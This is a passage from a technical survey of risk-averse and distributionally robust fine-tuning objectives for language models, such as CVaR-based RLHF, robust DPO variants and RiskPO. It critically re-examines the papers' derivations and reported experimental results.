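If all five models score a second answer 5, the mean rule ranks the first answer higher, the minimum rule ranks the second higher, and the pessimistic reward switches to the second when λ falls below about 2.6. At λ = 0.4, the variance rule gives the first answer a reward of 1, although no model scored it below 2. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five scores estimate the higher cumulants in the exact formula poorly. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five normally distributed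 scores.

In this derivation λ weights two penalties, one on the policy's distance from P and one on the adversary's distance from p. Hahami and colleagues use the same weight for both for simplicity and say that the two need not be equal. With equal weights, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor proportional to the harmonic mean of exp(U/λ) across the ensemble. That mean is small if even one model gives the answer a low score. Averaging the scores first would give the geometric mean instead. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the arithmetic mean, so disagreement raises an answer's reward. Uncertainty alone therefore does not require pessimism, which the developer chooses in order to guard against reward hacking.

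The adversary also acts on each answer separately, like the adversary with a fresh budget at each step in a Markov decision process. Suppose two reward models score answer A at 0 and 10, answer B at 10 and 0, and answer C at 4 and 4. The minimum rule gives A and B a reward of 0 and so favours C. But a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability has an expected reward of 5 under either model. The minimum rule undervalues this policy because it takes the lower score for each answer separately, even though the low scores for A and B come from different models.

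A more serious limit is that the adversary can only use rewards that have positive probability under p. If every model in the ensemble scores a worthless answer 10, the answer's pessimistic reward is 10 for every λ. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and co-authors that the models in an ensemble can share such failures, and they stress that p must be well calibrated. They report no training experiment, so they don't show whether tying the variance penalty to λ works better in practice than tuning it.

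## Fine-tuning experiments with tail-risk and robust objectives

The penalties in the last section limit how far a policy moves from its reference model, but the policy still maximises an average reward. Since 2024, several groups have replaced that average with a risk measure or a worst-case expectation. The risks their methods protect against depend on what they treat as random, which may be the answers to one prompt, the preference pairs in the training data, or the scores on a group of questions. Most of their tests involve a shift outside the resulting uncertainty set.

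### The worst answers to one prompt

In 2024 Chaudhary and co-authors proposed risk-averse RLHF, which replaces the expected reward for each prompt with CVaR. Because higher rewards are better, the tail here contains the lowest-scoring answers. The algorithm samples answers, ranks them by reward and updates the policy on the lowest-ranked ones. With this method, developers have to choose α before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a medical service and a creative-writing tool could use the same model with different values of α.

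Let G be an answer's reward minus λ log w, where w is the answer's likelihood ratio to the reference policy. For each prompt, the objective is

CVaR of G = max over t of { t − E[(t − G)+]/α },

which is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with the signs reversed. A small network predicts the threshold t from the prompt and α, and training adjusts this network and the policy together. All answers above t count as equally good. Below t, each unit of shortfall costs 1/α, so at α = 0.1 an answer one unit short loses ten. The model also stores five sets of small changes to its attention weights, and another small network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of the smallest model tested.

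The adversary corresponding to CVaR at level α can make any answer to a prompt up to 1/α times as likely. A user who asks the same question five times and acts on the worst reply is at most five times as likely to act on any given reply as a user who asks once, so their expected score is at least the CVaR at α = 0.2. However, the objective takes a plain average over prompts, so very safe answers to one prompt can still offset dangerous answers to another.

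Liu and colleagues trained on five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested on four levels in between. The tasks were continuing film reviews positively, continuing text without toxicity, and avoiding harmful answers. They scored 64 answers to each test prompt and averaged the lowest 13, 26, 39 or 52. The table gives the results on harmful answers for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, as the mean and standard deviation over five training runs:

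| Policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 ± 0.09 | −2.66 ± 0.10 | −2.60 ± 0.08 | −2.38 ± 0.16 |
| Chaudhary's method, always α = 0.9 | 5.57 ± 0.22 | 6.62 ± 0.22 | 7.55 ± 0.23 | 8.74 ± 0.22 |
| Chaudhary's method, always α = 0.1 | 8.48 ± 0.23 | 8.68 ± 0.20 | 9.06 ± 0.21 | 9.14 ± 0.20 |
| Chaudhary's method, retrained for each α | 8.58 ± 0.19 | 8.73 ± 0.17 | 9.10 ± 0.19 | 9.21 ± 0.23 |
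| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 ± 0.16 | 8.71 ± 0.18 | 9.08 ± 0.20 | 9.19 ± 0.22 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the retrained ones, but so does the policy trained only at α = 0.1. That policy even beats the α = 0.9 policy at α = 0.8, where training for the worst tenth should hurt performance. An adjustable α is useful only if there is a trade-off between risk levels, and this task shows little trade-off. The film reviews show a larger one. At α = 0.8, the fixed policy scores 0.79 and the adjustable model scores 0.90, but the standard deviations are 0.20 or more.

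The scoring model also supplied the training rewards. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues used another language model to compare answers for safety. On the harm task, the best fixed policy won between 41.5% and 47.3% of comparisons with the adjustable model, which is somewhat better evidence for adjusting α.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. On the harm task, the policy trained at α = 0.7 averages 8.78 over its lowest 39 answers and 9.16 over its lowest 52. Together with the policy's other two averages, these figures imply that answers 27 to 39 average 12.64 and answers 40 to 52 average 10.30. The answers are sorted from lowest to highest, so the second average should be at least as high as the first. Drawing fresh answers for each level could disturb the order, but the gap is large for runs that vary so little.

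Each fixed policy built on Pythia-2.8B beats its 70M counterpart by exactly 0.05 on harm, 0.01 on sentiment and 0.005 on toxicity at every test level, across 60 comparisons in all. On the harm task, the policies built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70M ones by 0.11 in 18 of 20 cases and by 0.12 in the other two. Separately trained models would not normally differ by such uniform amounts, so these results need an explanation before they can count as confirmation at a larger scale.

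The test prompts came from a held-out fifth of the same data, and "unseen" referred to the value of α. The experiment therefore shows a better tail on the training distribution, but it does not test whether the improvement holds when the distribution of prompts or users changes.

### Preference pairs that count for more

DPO's loss on a pair of answers is small when the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference policy does. A robust version can treat the pair as random and minimise the worst-case expected loss over a ball of distributions. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) do this for a relative-entropy ball and for a Wasserstein ball in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

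The relative-entropy version, KLDPO, weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ) for a fixed τ. This is exponential tilting, so in practice the method penalizes divergence with coefficient τ, and the corresponding radius changes during training. At the start, every pair has a loss of log 2, so the weights are equal. For the larger models, Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.005 or 0.01. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss exceeds another's by 0.05 gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so a single pair can dominate an update.

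The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. If an adversary moves each example by a small amount, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the displacement. When the root-mean-square displacement is at most ρ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average rise to

ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input),

and WDPO adds this quantity to the ordinary DPO loss. The theorem behind the approximation lets ρ shrink like 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows. That suits sampling error but not a change in users' preferences.

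Xu and colleagues also bound the error in the fitted parameters for a simple class of policies. Their bound for both robust methods shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving the robust bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. They leave open whether a better analysis would close this gap.

Their first experiment changes the preferences directly. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on labels drawn from a mixture of two rewards, weighted 90% for expressing fear and 10% for expressing anger. They then scored the policies under mixtures with more weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture, and its score fell steadily as the weight on anger grew, while both robust methods stayed roughly level.

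This is the best-matched test of the group, because a relative-entropy ball of moderate size contains the shift. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the log-odds of a label lie between −1 and 1, and no label has a probability above 0.73. Even if every preference reversed from 0.73 to 0.27, the relative entropy would be only 0.46. Reweighting can give more weight to pairs whose labels happened to favour anger, although it cannot flip the label on a recorded pair. However, the test measures the reward of newly written answers, whereas the guarantee concerns the loss on preference pairs. It also uses only one small model and two emotions.

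In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences built from two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity. They scored it on five measures, most of them not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. A method that gives up some performance on the original preferences to gain robustness should not do better on every measure, so part of the advantage may come from better training in general.

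The third experiment used a public leaderboard of tasks with checkable answers. The columns below that matter most are IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH, which contains competition problems, and MUSR, which tests reasoning over long stories:

| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
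| Llama 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains on IFEval and MATH are large, but so is its loss on MUSR with the 8B model. The paper reports no spread for these scores. DPO's MATH score is lower for the 8B model than for the 3B model, which suggests that DPO damaged the larger one. Without scores from before fine-tuning, we cannot tell whether KLDPO improved the model or only damaged it less than DPO did. The uncertainty set does not explain the gains, because reweighting preference pairs cannot turn them into math test questions.

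### Total variation in small batches

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply a total-variation ball when fitting the reward model, when training a policy on that reward, and in DPO. Each time, they find the worst-case weights within a batch and use them to reweight the gradients. In policy training, the random quantity is the policy's penalised reward across prompts, so the ball covers changes in the mix of prompts users send.

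In a batch of sixteen, the batch size per processor used for reward models, a radius of 0.2 moves a fifth of the weight from the smallest losses to the largest one, so the pair with the largest loss counts 4.2 times as much as usual. A ball of the same radius around the full data set of 400,000 pairs would give the worst pair a fifth of all the weight. Within a batch, a pair's weight depends only on its rank, so on average the method minimises a rank-weighted loss in which no pair counts more than 4.2 times as much as usual. This limit is probably an advantage, since the worst of 400,000 pairs may well have the wrong label.

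Mandal and colleagues state that the gap between the batch objective and the full one shrinks like √((log n)/n) for batches of n pairs, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At a radius of 0.2, the full worst case is about 0.2, while a batch of a thousand almost always gives 0. If pairs with a loss of 1 are rarer still, even larger batches will miss them.

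They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that a reward model based on Gemma 2B ranked correctly, with standard errors from five runs:

| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
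| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |

At the best radius, the average gain of 0.6 points is about one standard error of the difference. Reasoning improves by 4.6 points, nearly two standard errors, and hard chat falls by 2.5 points, more than three standard errors. Mandal and colleagues chose the best radius using the same test results, which biases its scores slightly upward. With the larger Mistral 7B, standard training had the highest average, 79.3, compared with 78.8 at a radius of 0.2 and 77.6 at 0.1.

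Single-run results deserve little weight here. At a radius of 0.4, one run averaged 74.6 on RewardBench, but the average of five runs was 61.0. In another experiment, Mandal and colleagues removed one source of conversations from the training data, which should make the test sets less familiar. They report the standard reward model's scores twice, once beside the total-variation results and once beside the chi-square results. Its MT Bench score was 75.8 the first time and 73.6 the second, and its scores on the other two test sets also differed by more than a point. Most of the gains and losses from robust training are no larger than these differences.

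The headline result for policy training is a rise in the reasoning score from 45.9% to 55.9% at a radius of 0.1, in one run of Gemma. A pair counts as correct if the policy gives the better answer the higher probability. The score covers one mathematics part and six programming parts. The rise is weak evidence of better reasoning, and it comes entirely from mathematics, which went from 14.1% to 38.3%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. All six programming scores fell, from 77.6% to 73.5% on average.

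On two other test sets, the same radius beat standard policy training by 1.2 and 1.7 points, but a radius of 0.2 did slightly worse than standard training on both. Mistral's reported gains were far larger, for example from 31.3% to 57.8% on MT Bench. However, if the measure is again the share of pairs ranked correctly, the standard policy's 31.3% is much worse than guessing, so its training had probably failed.

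The DPO results are more consistent. They cover a held-out part of the training source (Unified-Feedback) and two sets from elsewhere, again with Gemma:

| Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

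Mistral shows a similar pattern in single runs. At a radius of 0.4, it gains 2.0 points on Unified-Feedback, 5.1 on HHH Alignment and 4.4 on MT Bench.

Gemma's steadiest improvement is on the training source, where there is no shift and a robust objective should somewhat hurt performance. Extra weight on large losses acts like a steeper loss function, as we saw with classifiers, so the improvement may only mean that a steeper loss suits this task better. The other two test sets also lie outside the ball, because their prompts and answers are not in the training data. Improvement on them depends on how similar the new pairs are to the training pairs, which the radius does not measure.

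All these results come from the groups that proposed the methods. The two studies of robust DPO support each other to some extent, since they used different uncertainty sets, models and data, and the robust versions usually beat standard DPO in both. Both studies also found gains that their uncertainty sets cannot explain.

### Bundles of questions with checkable answers

When a program can check an answer, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also tends to make a model's answers less varied during training, which researchers call entropy collapse. This makes the model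 less likely to find new solutions.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, blame both problems on maximising the average. They group several questions into a bundle, take one answer to each, and apply a risk measure to the number of correct answers. Scores in the lowest fraction α of bundles get weight 1 + ω, scores between the α and β quantiles get weight 1, and the best scores get none. Suppose a bundle has five questions, the two quantiles are 1 and 4 correct answers, and ω = 1. The training signal shared by every answer in the bundle is then:

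| Correct answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first correct answer is worth 2 and the fifth is worth nothing, so the objective is averse to risk. Ren and colleagues report that it beat GRPO in mathematics, programming and questions that combine text with other media, both on single-answer accuracy and on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. They credit risk aversion with sustaining exploration.

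Work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with exponential utility, another approach to the same kind of task, attributes wider exploration to risk seeking instead of risk aversion. The two methods apply their risk measures to different things, so these explanations need not conflict.

### Risk seeking over answers, risk aversion over questions

Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly. Maximising entropic risk over the answers to that question gives the score

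λ log(1 − p + p exp(1/λ)).

Maximising this formula for a reward, instead of minimising it for a loss, makes the model risk-seeking. The score is the best-case expectation under a relative-entropy penalty, so maximising it does not protect against an unfavourable shift.

The score is concave in p, so each extra percentage point raises the score less than the one before. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The concavity comes from the logarithm. Without it, the average of exp(reward/λ) is 1 − p + p exp(1/λ), which is linear in p, and averaging this over questions ranks policies the same way as plain accuracy.

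The next table shows how much each objective gains from a small increase in p, at λ = 0.5. The GRPO row follows from its division by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), for large groups of answers. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Objective | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk seeking over answers | 2.42 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Risk aversion over answers | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.95 |
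| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Risk aversion over the answers to a single question would direct training towards questions the model can nearly always solve, which is the opposite of exploration. GRPO already gives extra weight to both hard and easy questions, so Ren and colleagues are wrong to treat it as a plain average.

Risk seeking over answers and risk aversion over questions can favour the same model. Suppose model A answers every question correctly half the time, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so both have the same average accuracy. Risk seeking over answers scores A at 0.72 and B at 0.5, and pass@32 scores A at nearly 1 and B at 0.5. Risk aversion over questions also ranks A higher, because B never solves some of them.

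That removes the apparent contradiction but does not support Ren and colleagues' explanation. Their objective draws the questions in a bundle independently at random, so each answer is correct independently with a probability equal to the model's average accuracy. The number of correct answers therefore has a binomial distribution that depends only on that average. Models A and B have the same distribution of bundle scores, so any risk measure applied to that distribution gives them the same value. Before clipping and other practical adjustments, the expected update points in the same direction as an update for average accuracy.

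The entropy argument has the same problem. Ren and colleagues show that entropy falls, to first order, in proportion to the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its training signal. For a single question whose answers are scored as right or wrong, the expected signal is a constant plus a multiple of the score. The risk measure changes only the multiple, so slower entropy collapse could simply result from smaller steps.

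Bundling still provides a signal when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, but any difference in signal between those answers comes from the other questions in their bundles, so it cannot show which wrong answer was closest to being right.

The objective also gives little protection against a harder exam. Suppose no bundle can be given more than twice its usual weight. If hard questions become c times as common, a bundle of five hard questions becomes c⁵ times as common. Since c⁵ can be at most 2, c can be at most about 1.15.

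The gains over GRPO may still be real, but they probably come from something other than risk aversion, such as equal weights across questions or a different pattern of noise in the updates. Setting ω = 0 and β = 1 would test this, because it keeps the bundles but makes the objective average accuracy. Putting several answers to the same question, or questions of similar difficulty, in each bundle would make bundle scores depend on how accuracy varies between questions, and the same risk-averse objective would then favour hard questions.
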